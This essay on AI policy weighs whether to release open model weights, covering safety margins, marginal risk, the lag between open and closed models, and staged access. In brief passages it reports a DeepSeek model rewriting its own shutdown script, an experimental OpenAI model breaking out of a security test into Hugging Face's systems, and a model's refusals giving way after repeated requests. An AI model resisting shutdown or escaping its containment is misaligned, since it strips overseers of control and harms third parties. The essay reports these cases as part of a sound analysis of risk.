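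To fairly measure how a model's performance changes with its budget, testers have to tell the model its budget and make separate runs at several sizes. They can't cut long runs short to see what a smaller budget would have achieved, because a model may plan differently if it expects to work for a week rather than a day, as METR points out.

Such work is expensive, but some of it may be avoidable. *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, by Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues, examines how success on individual tasks changes as a single run gets longer. Only 20 runs of up to 1 million tokens were enough to tell successive generations of models apart. The full test used five runs on each of 107 tasks, with up to 50 million tokens per run, so its total token limit was more than 1,000 times as large. However, the researchers found it hard to predict which new tasks a newer model would solve.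 Those tasks matter most for safety, so small tests may be better for ranking models than for warning of a new ability.

Testers and outside groups would also have to record how many different set-ups they tried, including the failures, and how many worked. Without those records, nobody could replace the invented one in 1,000 with a real number. Hosting companies could supply the remaining figure, the price of running the same weights year after year.

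Developers make release decisions without these numbers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's policy on gains from later techniques: "we incorporate this uncertainty into our assessments". The reviewers gave the policy partial credit because it didn't specify how large the uncertainty was or how much margin the developer left for it.

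## Setting a safety margin

A developer can leave room for the gains outsiders make after release, even without a reliable forecast of them. Its policy sets a capability threshold, the level of a dangerous ability at which it must add safeguards or hold the model back. A safety margin is the gap the developer requires between that threshold and the ability its testers measured. The margin has to allow for measurement error, the gains outsiders are likely to make over the relevant period, and uncertainty about both.

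### How a 20-fold margin can disappear

Suppose a policy forbids publishing the weights of any model with a time horizon of 40 hours (about a working week) or more on hacking tasks. Testers give a model 2.5 million tokens per task and measure a horizon of 2 hours, so the model seems safe by a factor of 20.

But AISI's results suggest that a budget of 50 million tokens would raise the horizon about 7 times, to 14 hours. Attackers could afford that budget on the day of release, so this gain is a correction to the measurement. A later tenfold fall in the price of running the model would raise the horizon by another factor of about 4.5:

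$$2 \times 7 \times 4.5 = 63 \text{ hours}$$

The model is now well past the threshold, although nobody has improved its scaffold or trained it further. Gains from a better scaffold or further training would need a separate factor.

As a general rule, a model passes only if

$$H \times B \times G \times U < T$$

*H* is the measured horizon and *T* is the threshold. *B* corrects the measurement, *G* covers expected gains, and *U* covers uncertainty about *B* and *G*. With *B* at 7 and *G* at 4.5, a model passes only if its measured horizon is below 40 / (7 × 4.5) hours, or about 76 minutes.

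Choosing *U* is harder. The 63-hour figure assumes a power law, while the logarithmic curve gives 23 hours, which is below the threshold. Even under a power law, the example model crosses the threshold only if the exponent, which measures how strongly the model responds to extra tokens, is above about 0.57. The closed models AISI tested had exponents of 0.60 and 0.65, but an open model's exponent could be above or below that value.

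Suppose the developer thinks that *B* could be too low by a factor of 2 and *G* by a factor of 3. If both errors happened together, *U* would have to be 6. If the errors are independent, they are unlikely to be that large at the same time, and the usual way to combine them gives a smaller number:

$$U = e^{\sqrt{(\ln 2)^2 + (\ln 3)^2}} \approx 3.7$$

| What the margin allows for | Total margin | Highest measured horizon that passes |
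|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 40 hours |
| Token budget | 7 | 5.7 hours |
| Token budget and one tenfold price fall | 31.5 | 76 minutes |
| The same, plus independent errors | about 116 | 21 minutes |
| The same, plus both errors at their worst | 189 | 13 minutes |

The errors may well not be independent here, because both *B* and *G* would be too low for a model that responds unusually strongly to extra tokens.

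The size of *G* also depends on how long the margin has to last. If the developer expects other open models to offer the same ability within six months, *G* may need to cover only six months of gains. If the threshold marks an ability that no attacker should ever get from these weights, *G* has to cover gains for as long as the weights remain useful.

### What the European Union requires

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm. They can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission's enforcement powers, which include recalling a model, start on 2 August 2026.

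The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) requires developers who sign it to define measurable tiers of dangerous capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. When developers judge whether a risk is acceptable, they must add a safety margin that is "appropriate for the systemic risk". The margin must account for capability improvements after the assessment, tests that failed to draw out the model's full ability, the past accuracy of similar assessments, and safeguards that attackers might get around.

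This covers everything in the formula, but the code sets no minimum size for the margin. Developers must explain their margins to the EU's AI Office before release and describe the foreseeable conditions under which their reasoning would no longer hold. The public may see only a summary. If a risk becomes unacceptable later, the code requires developers to restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary. These steps would achieve little for a model with open weights.

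The rules on elicitation are more specific and require testers to be at least as good at eliciting a model's capabilities as the people likely to misuse it. This should reduce measurement error at release, but only the safety margin can account for elicitation methods developed later.

The code doesn't specify how skilled or rich these people are, but for its rules against the theft of weights, it describes one type of attacker as roughly ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on an operation. A tester could use that description. AISI paid about $10 on average for a hacking attempt with up to 50 million tokens, so €1 million would buy at least 100,000 attempts.

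Samwald and colleagues also consider at least 20 business days appropriate for most tests and apply the same standard to outside evaluators. AISI had three business days with Claude Opus 4.6. A developer that gives testers so little time should use a larger *B*.

Developers can skip some of the requirements if a model is "similarly safe" to one that has already passed. The new model must score no higher than the old one on quick benchmarks, apart from negligible or harmless differences, and the developer must leave a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for gaps in its knowledge. Two models with equal scores can differ greatly in how much they can improve, as gpt-oss and Llama 2 showed, so this margin should also reflect how thoroughly the developer trained each model.

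### Developers' own buffers

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, Anthropic planned to test its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a unit that counts better training methods as if they were extra computing. It also planned to keep a sixfold buffer so that it could safely continue training while the tests ran.

Anthropic didn't design that buffer for open weights, and it would not last long if applied to them. If later techniques improve a model as much as tripling its computing would each year, as Anthropic informally estimated, they use up a sixfold buffer in about 20 months. At the tenfold rate SaferAI forecast, the buffer lasts about nine months. That may be enough for a company that retests its own models every few months and can change how it offers them.

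As of November 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) listed safety frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, but none from the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.AI and Alibaba. Some of these frameworks include numbers. For example, xAI (2025) describes its own as setting quantitative thresholds for malicious use and loss of control. But if a framework sets a numerical threshold without a numerical margin, the developer can still decide how close to the threshold is acceptable.

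METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers, bases the margin on the level of uncertainty. Its threshold for hacking is a 50% success rate on challenges that take a typical expert eight hours. The 2-hour model in the example would be below this threshold on its measured score, but would reach it after the token correction alone. AISI measures horizons at an 80% success rate, so the same model's horizon would be even longer at METR's 50% standard.

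Under the template, developers of a model above the hacking threshold should check the identity of customers who want advanced hacking abilities and monitor what they do. Developers can't do either with open weights, so the template would in effect rule out an open release. For chemical and biological weapons, it explicitly rules out open release.

### DeepSeek's three tiers

On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek, whose open models are among the most widely used, published a 12-page summary of a policy that requires a safety margin for some releases. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), the company will assign each model to one of three tiers in each risk category: hacking, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control.

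| Tier | Ability in the area concerned | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Standard assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier models | Analysis of how close the risk is to a "red line", strict safeguards, and approval by DeepSeek's ethics committee |
| L3 | At least equal to the frontier models | No release unless the analysis shows a documented margin below the red line |

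DeepSeek will also test every candidate for open release without the filters that run on its own servers. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that in an outside evaluation by Concordia AI, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without filters and 12% with them. But testing without filters does not remove the refusals trained into the model itself.

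The journalist 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, lists what DeepSeek will record about each danger: its severity and likelihood, the uncertainty and its sources, and how much the release adds to the risk, both alone and together with other releases.

The policy doesn't specify how large the margin must be. ChinaTechNews notes that DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits, and hasn't committed to publishing its full margin analyses for the most capable models. 程 describes the margin's size as a question the whole industry still has to work out. Outsiders have good reason to want to see the analyses, because the ethics committee includes product and operations staff as well as safety and legal staff.

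Comparing models reduces one source of error, because a small token budget can lower every score without changing the ranking. But L1 models need no margin, even though a model that scores just below the strongest open model may have more room to improve.

### How cryptographers leave room for better attacks

Cryptographers have long had to publish designs that attackers can study for decades. They measure a design's strength by the number of operations the best-known attack needs, usually written as a power of two. They commonly treat 2¹²⁸ operations as the minimum for safety and try to keep a margin above it because attacks improve. This margin resembles the one a model developer needs because, unlike differential privacy, it gives no guarantee against future methods.

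HAWK shows how such a reserve can fail. It is a scheme for digital signatures, which let a computer check who sent a message, and it was designed to resist quantum computers. On 14 May 2026, after 18 months of evaluation, the US standards agency NIST moved it into the third round of a competition for new standards (*Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures*, 2026). Eleven weeks later, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, which experts had by then been reviewing for two years. The company's Mythos Preview model had found the attack in about 60 hours of work, at a cost of about $100,000, with occasional guidance from one researcher who was not an expert in this kind of cryptography.

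The table combines Anthropic's figures for the smallest version, which the designers offered as a challenge, with estimates from *Beyond LWE* (2026) for the larger versions.

| Version | Cost of best attack before | Cost after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 | 2⁶⁴ | 2³⁸ | 67 million times |
| HAWK-512 | 2¹⁵⁰ | 2¹⁰⁸ | 4.4 trillion times |
| HAWK-1024 | 2²⁸⁸ | 2¹⁸² | 2¹⁰⁶ times |

HAWK-512 had a margin of 2²², or about 4 million times, above the usual minimum, far more than the 20-fold margin in the hacking example. The attack still reduced the work needed to break it to 2¹⁰⁸ operations, far below that minimum. Nobody can carry out that many operations today, but the designers withdrew HAWK-512 from the competition the next day. They could have restored its strength by doubling the size of its keys, but the cryptographer Matthew Green points out in *some notes about anthropics new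 results* (2026) that efficiency was the whole reason to prefer HAWK over its rivals.

There had been warnings about HAWK. In a discussion of NIST's May decision, *Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates* (2026), one participant quoted the agency's concern about its "relatively novel security assumptions". Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, says in Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) that three or four earlier attacks had come very close. He admits the team went "one step too far" in pursuit of efficiency. A human researcher reached similar results later the same week, so someone would probably have found the weakness soon without the model.

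AES, the standard cipher for encrypting data, has held up much better. It scrambles its input in at least ten rounds, and researchers measure progress by how many rounds they can break. Mythos Preview made the best attack on seven rounds 200 to 800 times faster, but did not break eight. Green notes that the work it improved on dates from 2013. The unbroken rounds are the safety margin, and people have good reason to trust it because years of attacks have barely reduced it.

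A model developer can apply the same reasoning. The margin should be larger if scores were still rising when the testers ran out of time or tokens, as they were in AISI's hacking tests. It can be smaller if several skilled teams have tried for a long time and gained little, but few models have been tested that thoroughly before release.

Cryptographers can also recover more easily than developers of open-weight models when a safety margin proves too small. NIST looks for standards built on different kinds of mathematics so that users have an alternative if one fails. *NIST Narrows the Field* (2026) compares this to insurance. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that in December 2026 US agencies said AI companies had found weaknesses in some cryptography now in use. The agencies saw no immediate, widespread threat, but the National Security Agency urged operators of the most sensitive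 government networks to speed up their move to newer methods. Users have good reason to replace a weak cipher, but attackers who have a dangerous model will want to keep it. This is an argument for giving open weights a larger margin than a cipher, relative to how quickly attacks on each improve.

### Whether guesswork can block every release

A reviewer who dislikes open weights could set *U* at 50 instead of 3.7, and hardly any useful model would pass. Nobody could prove the reviewer wrong, because the gains haven't happened yet. Blocking a release also gives up the benefits of open weights, which according to DeepSeek include defensive tools that people can adapt. Samwald and colleagues accept that scrutiny should be proportionate to the risk and also endorse precaution where the data are too poor for a complete assessment, but they don't settle how to balance the two.

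Leaving out the margin is still a guess, because it amounts to setting every factor at 1. AISI's measurements already show that 1 is too low for tests with small token budgets.

A developer can also pay for measurements to replace some of the guesses. In the hacking example, the decision depends on whether the horizon at 500 million tokens is closer to 23 hours or 63. If costs rise in proportion to tokens, each run would cost about $100, so five attempts at each of 70 tasks would cost $35,000. A result of 23 hours would leave a factor of 1.7 for uncertainty and other gains. A result of 63 hours would mean the reviewer was right to object. Creating the tasks would cost more than running them, because testers have very few that take a human expert 40 hours.

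Past results could help set *U*. Suppose a developer retested its last ten open models a year after release and found that nine of them had gained less than fivefold. A fivefold allowance would have been enough for 90% of those releases, and people could debate whether 90% is acceptable. The code's reference to the accuracy of past assessments is a step toward this approach, but developers would have to start collecting the results.

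The objection is right that adding caution at every step is a common mistake. If a committee halves the threshold and doubles the token correction to be safe, then multiplies by 3.7 for uncertainty, it has counted some of the same doubts more than once. It would do better to use its best estimate for each of the other numbers and put all the caution into *U*, where others can see and challenge it.

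This works for hacking because testers can express the threshold, the score and the gains in the same unit, which they usually can't do in biology. GPT-6 Astra scored 0.40 on OpenAI's protein test against a provisional threshold of 0.60, and nobody knows how far computing costs would have to fall, or training improve, to close that gap. Until someone measures this, a margin in biology will rest on expert judgement, and outsiders can check that judgement only if developers publish their reasons.

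## Deciding whether to release the weights

Developers who publish weights usually rely less on a safety margin than on marginal risk, which is how much a release adds to what attackers can already do. The two criteria can lead to different decisions. A very dangerous model adds little risk if equally dangerous ones are already public, while a weaker model can add a lot if it is the first of its kind that attackers can get.

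### Six steps for judging marginal risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, adapted the test from computer security. They propose six steps:

1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that exist without them.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
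5. Ask how easily new defences could counter the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" checked seven earlier studies of misuse against its steps for assessing the added risk of open models and found six incomplete. For example, a study of biological risk showed that open models could give accurate information about pandemic pathogens, but the same information was on the public internet.

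Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps themselves and reached different answers for different harms. They judged that the open models of the time added little to attackers' ability to find software flaws, because automated tools already existed and defenders could use the models too. For fake sexual images of real people, they found a considerable marginal risk, because anyone could adapt an open image model to depict a particular person, and many such models ran on a laptop. The steps still apply, but AI hacking has advanced so far since 2024 that the judgement about software flaws is out of date.

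Kapoor and colleagues warn that the test can't settle a release decision, because it doesn't compare the added risk with the benefits and can't cover dangers nobody has thought of.

### How OpenAI and Thinking Machines used the test

OpenAI gave marginal risk more weight for gpt-oss than for its earlier releases because it could do little after publishing the weights. Wallace and colleagues found that on most of the biology tests, some other open model already scored at or near the level of the released gpt-oss. They concluded that the release might add a little to what attackers could do in biology.

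Thinking Machines reasoned in a similar way about Inkling, which it released on 15 July 2026. It mainly asked whether the weights would add "material incremental risk" beyond existing open models. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) shows Inkling scoring below one of those models, GLM-5.2, on every reasoning and coding benchmark. Inkling completed 64% of a set of command-line tasks, and GLM-5.2 completed 83%.

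Thinking Machines did not treat a lower score as sufficient and also considered whether Inkling might make an existing ability easier to use, since the model accepts images and sound and users can readily customise it. For instance, a model that reads photographs might help someone who can't describe what went wrong in an experiment. After its own tests and those of four outside organisations, including FAR.AI on weapons and hacking, the company decided that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk.

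That is a reasonable conclusion about Inkling on the day of its release. The comparison is weaker evidence about later years, because models with the same score can differ in how much they can later be improved. It also doesn't show whether the existing open models were safe.

### How small steps add up

Suppose the best open model has a time horizon of 2 hours on hacking tasks, and the dangerous level begins at 40 hours. Each new open model has a horizon 15% longer than the last, and each developer truthfully reports that its release adds little. After 22 such releases, the horizon is about 43 hours, which is above the dangerous level.

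For this reason, Wallace and colleagues write that developers must consider absolute risk as well, meaning the total danger a model poses.

The baseline can move quickly, as it did in the summer of 2026. In June, GLM-5.2 was the strongest open model at hacking. UK AISI and CAISI then found that Kimi K3 scored 32% on a test of turning known flaws into attacks, against 24% for GLM-5.2. In the simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, against 11 for GLM-5.2, and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Moonshot then published the weights, TechInformed reports. In August, a developer with an equally capable model could have said that releasing it added nothing, although the same release would have been a clear advance in June.

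One remedy is to compare each model with a baseline from a fixed date as well as with the latest open models. Tse and colleagues recommend a similar step, periodically reviewing whether the cumulative trend has changed what developers should release. Absolute limits like those in safety frameworks serve the same purpose, as long as developers don't raise them whenever a competitor releases a stronger model.

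### Whether newer models overtake old ones first

A sceptic can accept that people will get more out of old weights and still not worry, because by the time anyone finds a better method, newer open models may have the same capabilities without it.

Open models do improve quickly. In July 2026, AISI estimated that they lagged closed models on hacking tasks by 4 to 7 months. The lag had been 6 to 10 months for open models from the first nine months of 2025. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports an average lag of four months since January 2026 on an index of general ability.

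Estimates of the lag vary with the tests. AISI put DeepSeek V4-Pro five months behind on short hacking tasks, while CAISI (2026) put it about eight months behind on a broader set of abilities. The lag may have changed since the summer. AISI cautioned that its result didn't predict whether open models would match the large jumps closed models made in April. In December, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) announced another jump, in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

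To compare later extraction with this progress, we can convert a gain into months. For the strongest models AISI tested, a tenfold larger token budget multiplies the time horizon by about 4.5. In May 2026, AISI reported that horizons on its hacking tasks had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, so a 4.5-fold gain equals

$$4.7 \times \log_2 4.5 \approx 10 \text{ months}$$

of ordinary progress. Leaving out any one model changes the doubling time to between 4.1 and 5.0 months, and the answer to between 9 and 11. Other assumptions change it more. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, estimated a doubling time of 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The steeper trend that AISI found with 50 million tokens per task would cut 4.7 months to about 2.9.

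| Doubling time | Basis | Progress equal to a 4.5-fold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 2.9 months | AISI's trend, made 60% steeper | 6 months |
| 4.7 months | AISI's main estimate | 10 months |
| 5.7 months | Lyptus Research | 12 months |
| 12 months | Invented slowdown | 26 months |

Suppose the old model was the best open model when it came out, and open models keep improving at AISI's main rate. If a method worth a 4.5-fold gain appears three months after release, the old model with that method will be ahead of newer open models for about seven more months. If the method takes a year to appear, newer models will already be better than the old model with the method applied.

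The objection is therefore strong against slow gains. If the horizon of the best open models doubled every 4.7 months, it would grow about 34-fold in two years, and a 4.5-fold gain from running an old model on cheaper chips would be small by comparison. But the objection is weak against gains that attackers can get immediately, for example by spending ten times as much per target.

Early gains could also use up defenders' preparation time. A new open model starts 4 to 7 months behind the closed models. A gain equal to ten months of progress would put it 3 to 6 months ahead of their published scores. Defenders could keep their lead only if they applied the same method to the closed models, which would also benefit from it.

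### If newer models gain too, or stop coming

A new method usually works on more than one model. If newer open models gain at least as much from it as an older one does, the older model won't become the most capable open model again. This is likely with large token budgets, which help recent models more than older ones.

The sceptic is then right about the old model, but the newer ones are more dangerous than their scores suggest. In the example with a 40-hour threshold, the best open model needs a 20-fold improvement to reach it. At AISI's main rate, that takes about 20 months, or about 10 if attackers can get 4.5 times as much out of every model. Later extraction then matters mostly for the next release decision, because developers would overestimate how much time they had.

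The objection also assumes that other developers will keep publishing stronger models. A developer can't safely excuse today's release by pointing to a more dangerous one expected next year, because somebody may decide against that release.

Most of the leading open models come from China, where the government could stop their release. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) argues that officials accept them because the economic and reputational benefits have so far outweighed the risks. That could change if a model were shown to help someone make a new pathogen, although officials might respond with targeted safeguards instead of a ban. Companies may also keep models closed for business reasons. Alibaba did so with its most powerful Qwen 3.6 model, then returned to publishing weights with Qwen 3.8.

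Open models could also fall further behind closed ones if their developers lost access to closed models. The Decoder reports that US science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models. If he is right and closed developers find a way to prevent distillation, the lag may grow.

If open releases slowed until horizons doubled only once a year, a 4.5-fold gain would keep an old model ahead for more than two years. If releases stopped, the last model released would remain the best one available to attackers, who would apply every later improvement in tools and training to it. The last release before a halt therefore needs the largest margin, but its developer may not know it is the last.

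Newer models also may not replace an old one for every attacker or subject. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Webster notes that the most capable open models can need millions of dollars in hardware to run at full capacity. Attackers who want to avoid hosting companies may have to keep using a smaller model, at least until small models catch up. In biology, developers may start to filter dangerous material from their training data, as O'Brien and colleagues did. An older, unfiltered model could then remain a better source of that material for years, even if newer models surpassed it at everything else.

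### Harms that fade and harms that last

Hacking ability becomes somewhat less useful as defenders repair their systems. If a model can find a certain kind of flaw, defenders can use it, or a stronger closed model, to find the same flaws first. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that Linux developers fixed more than a thousand flaws in one month in autumn 2026, and that large technology companies were fixing hundreds in one update. An attacker who extracts the same ability from an old model two years later will find that many of those flaws have been fixed.

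But a patch protects only the people who install it. Hospitals and factories often run old software for years, and a model that can exploit well-known weaknesses stays useful against them. The danger fades only as attackers' slowest targets update their software.

Nobody can update human bodies against a pathogen the way a company updates its servers, and vaccines take time to develop, make and distribute. Other defences can improve. Tse and colleagues mention mandatory checks by companies that sell custom DNA, and argue that the same model can be acceptable or unacceptable depending on how well society can absorb the harm. Without such defences, instructions that work today are likely to still work in ten years.

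The release of a newer open model is also less reassuring when the risk is a pathogen. If the newer model offers the same help, the older model's marginal risk falls, but the total danger does not, because both models remain in circulation and a single successful attack could kill a very large number of people.

Feedback from biology experiments is slow, so a developer can reasonably assume that attackers will later extract smaller gains from a released model in biology than in hacking. But the developer should count those gains over a much longer period.

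### Attacks with open models in late 2026

On 24 November 2026, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted cyberattacks. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that attackers had taken software that security teams built to test their own defences and combined it with cheap open models or with closed models bought from illegal resellers. The NCSC's post, quoted at length in *CTO at NCSC Summary* (Whitehouse, 2026), describes attackers who automatically searched organisations' internet-facing systems and tried to break into them in quick succession. Some services went down, and in other cases the attackers gained a foothold in the network.

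The attackers exploited only known weaknesses, and their tools gave them no abilities that a typical attacker lacked, but they gained speed and persistence at low cost. AISI's price comparison suggests why open models appeal to them. At the developers' list prices, a 100-million-token run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although V4-Pro got less far into the test network. The models' refusals aren't much of an obstacle either. V4-Pro occasionally refused one of AISI's hacking tasks, but it complied after a few repeated requests.

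This is the best public evidence of misuse, and it supports part of the case for caution. Attackers took scaffolds that others had built for a legitimate purpose and applied them to weights that were already public. The evidence doesn't show how much of the rise came from open models, because the NCSC also cites illegal access to closed ones. It also doesn't show how old the models were, so we can't tell whether attackers were getting more out of them than testers had.

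There is much less evidence for biology. In *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, Casper, Kamachee and colleagues (2026) treat a major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical attack as yet to happen, and make nine predictions about the first one. The safeguards in released models are unlikely to have prevented such an attack. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models, even with its safeguards intact. The lack of an attack is mildly reassuring about the open models of the past few years, but it is poor evidence about stronger ones, because a rare catastrophe gives no sign before it happens.

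### What people gain from open weights

Open weights also benefit cybersecurity, because defenders who depend on a closed model can lose its help in the middle of an attack. In the summer of 2026, an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a security test and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hall reports in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* that Hugging Face first tried to investigate with commercial American models, but they refused to analyse some of the malicious code, so it used a Chinese open-weight model instead.

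Open weights also help research beyond the study of a model's inner workings. Scientists need them to repeat an experiment after a company has retired the version they used. Kapoor and colleagues add that safety filters can spoil some studies, such as simulations of how people behave online, where the model must be able to produce offensive speech. Some research needs the training data as well as the weights, for example to trace a bias back to its source.

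Besides letting hospitals and banks keep confidential records in-house, open weights spread power more widely, because anyone can change what the model may say and do. With a closed model, only the developer can decide that. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, questions in Hall's article whether a few companies should hold the most powerful systems. He also doubts that American restrictions would keep comparable models from attackers, since developers elsewhere would publish them. However, Kapoor and colleagues expect open weights to do little to change how few companies supply chips and computing.

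A fair comparison measures both benefits and risks by what a release adds to existing open models. If Inkling adds little danger because similar open models exist, those models already provide some of its benefits too. Other benefits, such as a wider choice of suppliers, still grow with each release. Many hospitals, banks and communities that speak less common languages would be well served by a model far below any dangerous level of capability, so their needs are a strong argument for open models in general but a weaker one for publishing the most capable model available.

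### The value of waiting

A developer that holds a model back can still release it later, so waiting has value even when releasing it now looks better than never releasing it.

Suppose a release is worth 10 units of benefit if the model is safe. There is an 8% chance that later methods will extract a dangerous ability, which would cost 100 units. The expected value of releasing now is

$$0.92 \times 10 - 0.08 \times 100 = 1.2$$

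so the developer should prefer release to keeping the model closed for ever. Now suppose that six months' delay costs 2 units of benefit, but further testing in that time would expose the danger in half of the cases where it exists. The developer would then cancel the release in those cases, and waiting is worth

$$0.92 \times 8 - 0.04 \times 100 \approx 3.4$$

Waiting is better here because a bad release is permanent. If the developer could withdraw the model and limit the damage to 10 units, releasing at once would be worth 8.4 units and would be better than waiting.

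The result also depends on what the developer learns. If it learned nothing from six months of testing, the delay would only reduce the benefits, and the release would be worth −0.6. If the delay reduced the benefits by more than about 4.3 units, releasing now would be better even with what the developer learns from testing. That could easily happen, because models become outdated quickly. At AISI's main rate, the best models' horizons grow about 2.4-fold in six months, so users may have lost interest by the time the weights are released.

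Defences can also improve during the delay. Thinking Machines argues that a model held back today can become less risky as the world changes. This argument is strongest for hacking, where defenders can use the time to fix flaws. Defences against biological threats, such as better screening of DNA orders, would take longer to put in place, and six months might change very little.

Developers of open models get some of this information without waiting, because closed models with similar abilities have usually been in use for several months. Webster suggests that Chinese officials may be counting on American companies to run into new dangers first, leaving time to block a release. But closed models run behind filters and monitoring, so a few months without serious misuse doesn't show what people would do with the same abilities once those controls were gone. To learn that, someone has to attack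 the model during the delay as its future users would. Meanwhile, the developer can offer the model on its own servers, which gives users some of the benefits during the delay.

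## Staged access and testing after release

A developer that keeps its weights private can still let outsiders use the model, supervising them closely at first and giving them more freedom later. Several owners of sensitive data adopted similar arrangements after attackers showed how much their public releases revealed.

### How data holders restricted access

In 2008, Homer and colleagues showed that pooled DNA statistics could reveal who had taken part in a study. Two large funders of medical research, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the British charity the Wellcome Trust, then closed public access to such statistics and required researchers to apply for them. *Public Access to Genome-Wide Data* (Church, Heeney and colleagues, 2009) presents five different responses. George Church, a Harvard geneticist, objected that restrictions would shut out the people most likely to find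 something new, such as computer scientists from outside the field. He preferred to recruit volunteers who understood that their data would be public. Martin Bobrow wanted to keep the restrictions for the time being and punish anyone who deliberately re-identified participants.

Some studies restricted access too late. Johnson, Leslie and O'Donnell (2011), in *Temporal Trends in Results Availability from Genome-Wide Association Studies*, checked 643 studies, 144 of which had originally offered results for at least 500 DNA positions. By July 2010, 35 of the 144 had tightened access, but 84 still offered their results online or to journal subscribers. Some research groups had also republished large numbers of other teams' results. Johnson and colleagues warned that withdrawing published results doesn't make them safe, because people may have kept copies.

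In November 2018 the NIH reopened the statistics from most of its studies. Green (2018), in *Protecting Participants, Empowering Researchers*, says the agency knew of nobody who had used them to match a person to a study, except in research meant to show it was possible. Studies of isolated populations or stigmatised conditions could stay restricted. Institutions had six months to flag older studies as sensitive, according to UC Irvine's *An update to the NIH Policy for the Management of Genomics Summary* (2018).

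The lack of known cases is weak evidence by itself. But similar statistics kept appearing in journals and other databases throughout the ten years, so attackers had plenty of material, and the closure may have prevented little harm while slowing some research. The NIH could reverse the closure by changing a policy, but no policy change could have made dangerous statistics private again after they had been left public.

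The US Census Bureau lets researchers work with confidential records in supervised data centres. They need an approved project and must be fingerprinted, undergo a background check and swear an oath of confidentiality (Congressional Research Service, *Census Bureau Data*, 2025). Approval usually takes 12 to 24 weeks, and wrongful disclosure can bring up to five years in prison. Staff review all results before they leave the centre (Georgetown FSRDC, 2019). Researchers get far more detail than the public tables offer, but access takes longer and sometimes carries fees.

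UK Biobank, which holds health data on 500,000 volunteers, shows what can happen without that last review. Starting in 2012, it let approved researchers download data, then in 2024 it moved nearly all of them to an online platform that restricted downloads of individual records (UK Biobank, 2026). But nobody checked the results files that researchers took out. In April 2026, three sellers offered participants' data on a Chinese shopping site. In *Minister of State statement to the House of Commons*, Murray (2026) said at least one of the datasets appeared to cover all the volunteers. In two of the three cases, someone who was not registered on the project had gained access through a registered researcher's account.

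UK Biobank believes that nobody bought the data. It closed the platform to everyone until it could check what people exported, and Progress Educational Trust reports that a phased reopening was due to start in September. UK Biobank also has to follow up on the copies that researchers downloaded before 2024, and its contracts allow it to audit whether researchers have deleted them. In *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, Inoue and Viberg Johansson (2026) conclude from the incident that oversight has to continue after a researcher gains access.

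### What each stage reveals about a model

Model developers can widen access in similar steps. Each step lets the developer see some of what people might later extract from the weights.

| Stage | What users can do | What the developer learns | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Anything, including further training | What its own methods extract | Ideas its staff don't have |
| Vetted partners | Write prompts and build scaffolds, often with fewer filters | How the model performs on real systems | Gains from training, and attackers' methods |
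| Monitored public access | Write prompts and build scaffolds, behind filters | What people attempt, and how they try to get past the filters | What the model would have done with blocked requests |
| Hosted fine-tuning | Train the model on their own data | How much outside training adds | Methods that require the weights themselves |
| Downloadable weights | Anything | What people choose to publish | Private work |

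The stages differ in how much users can do, which is separate from how many people can do it. *Beyond Release* (2025) distinguishes releasing a model from giving people practical access to it, which also depends on computing resources and technical skill. A hosted model can reach anyone with an internet connection, while few people can run a model with trillions of parameters themselves.

During monitored public access, filters block the requests that matter most for safety, so the developer sees what people wanted but not how much the model could have helped them. The developer can still learn from harmless use. For example, if customers find a scaffold that doubles the model's success at ordinary programming, testers can try the same scaffold on hacking tasks.

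Hosted fine-tuning comes closer to what an attacker with the weights could do. Thinking Machines sells such a service, called Tinker. Customers supply their own data and training methods, while the company keeps the weights, monitors use and can cut off access. But customers who know the company is monitoring them are unlikely to train the model on weapons material, so the developer has to commission those tests itself.

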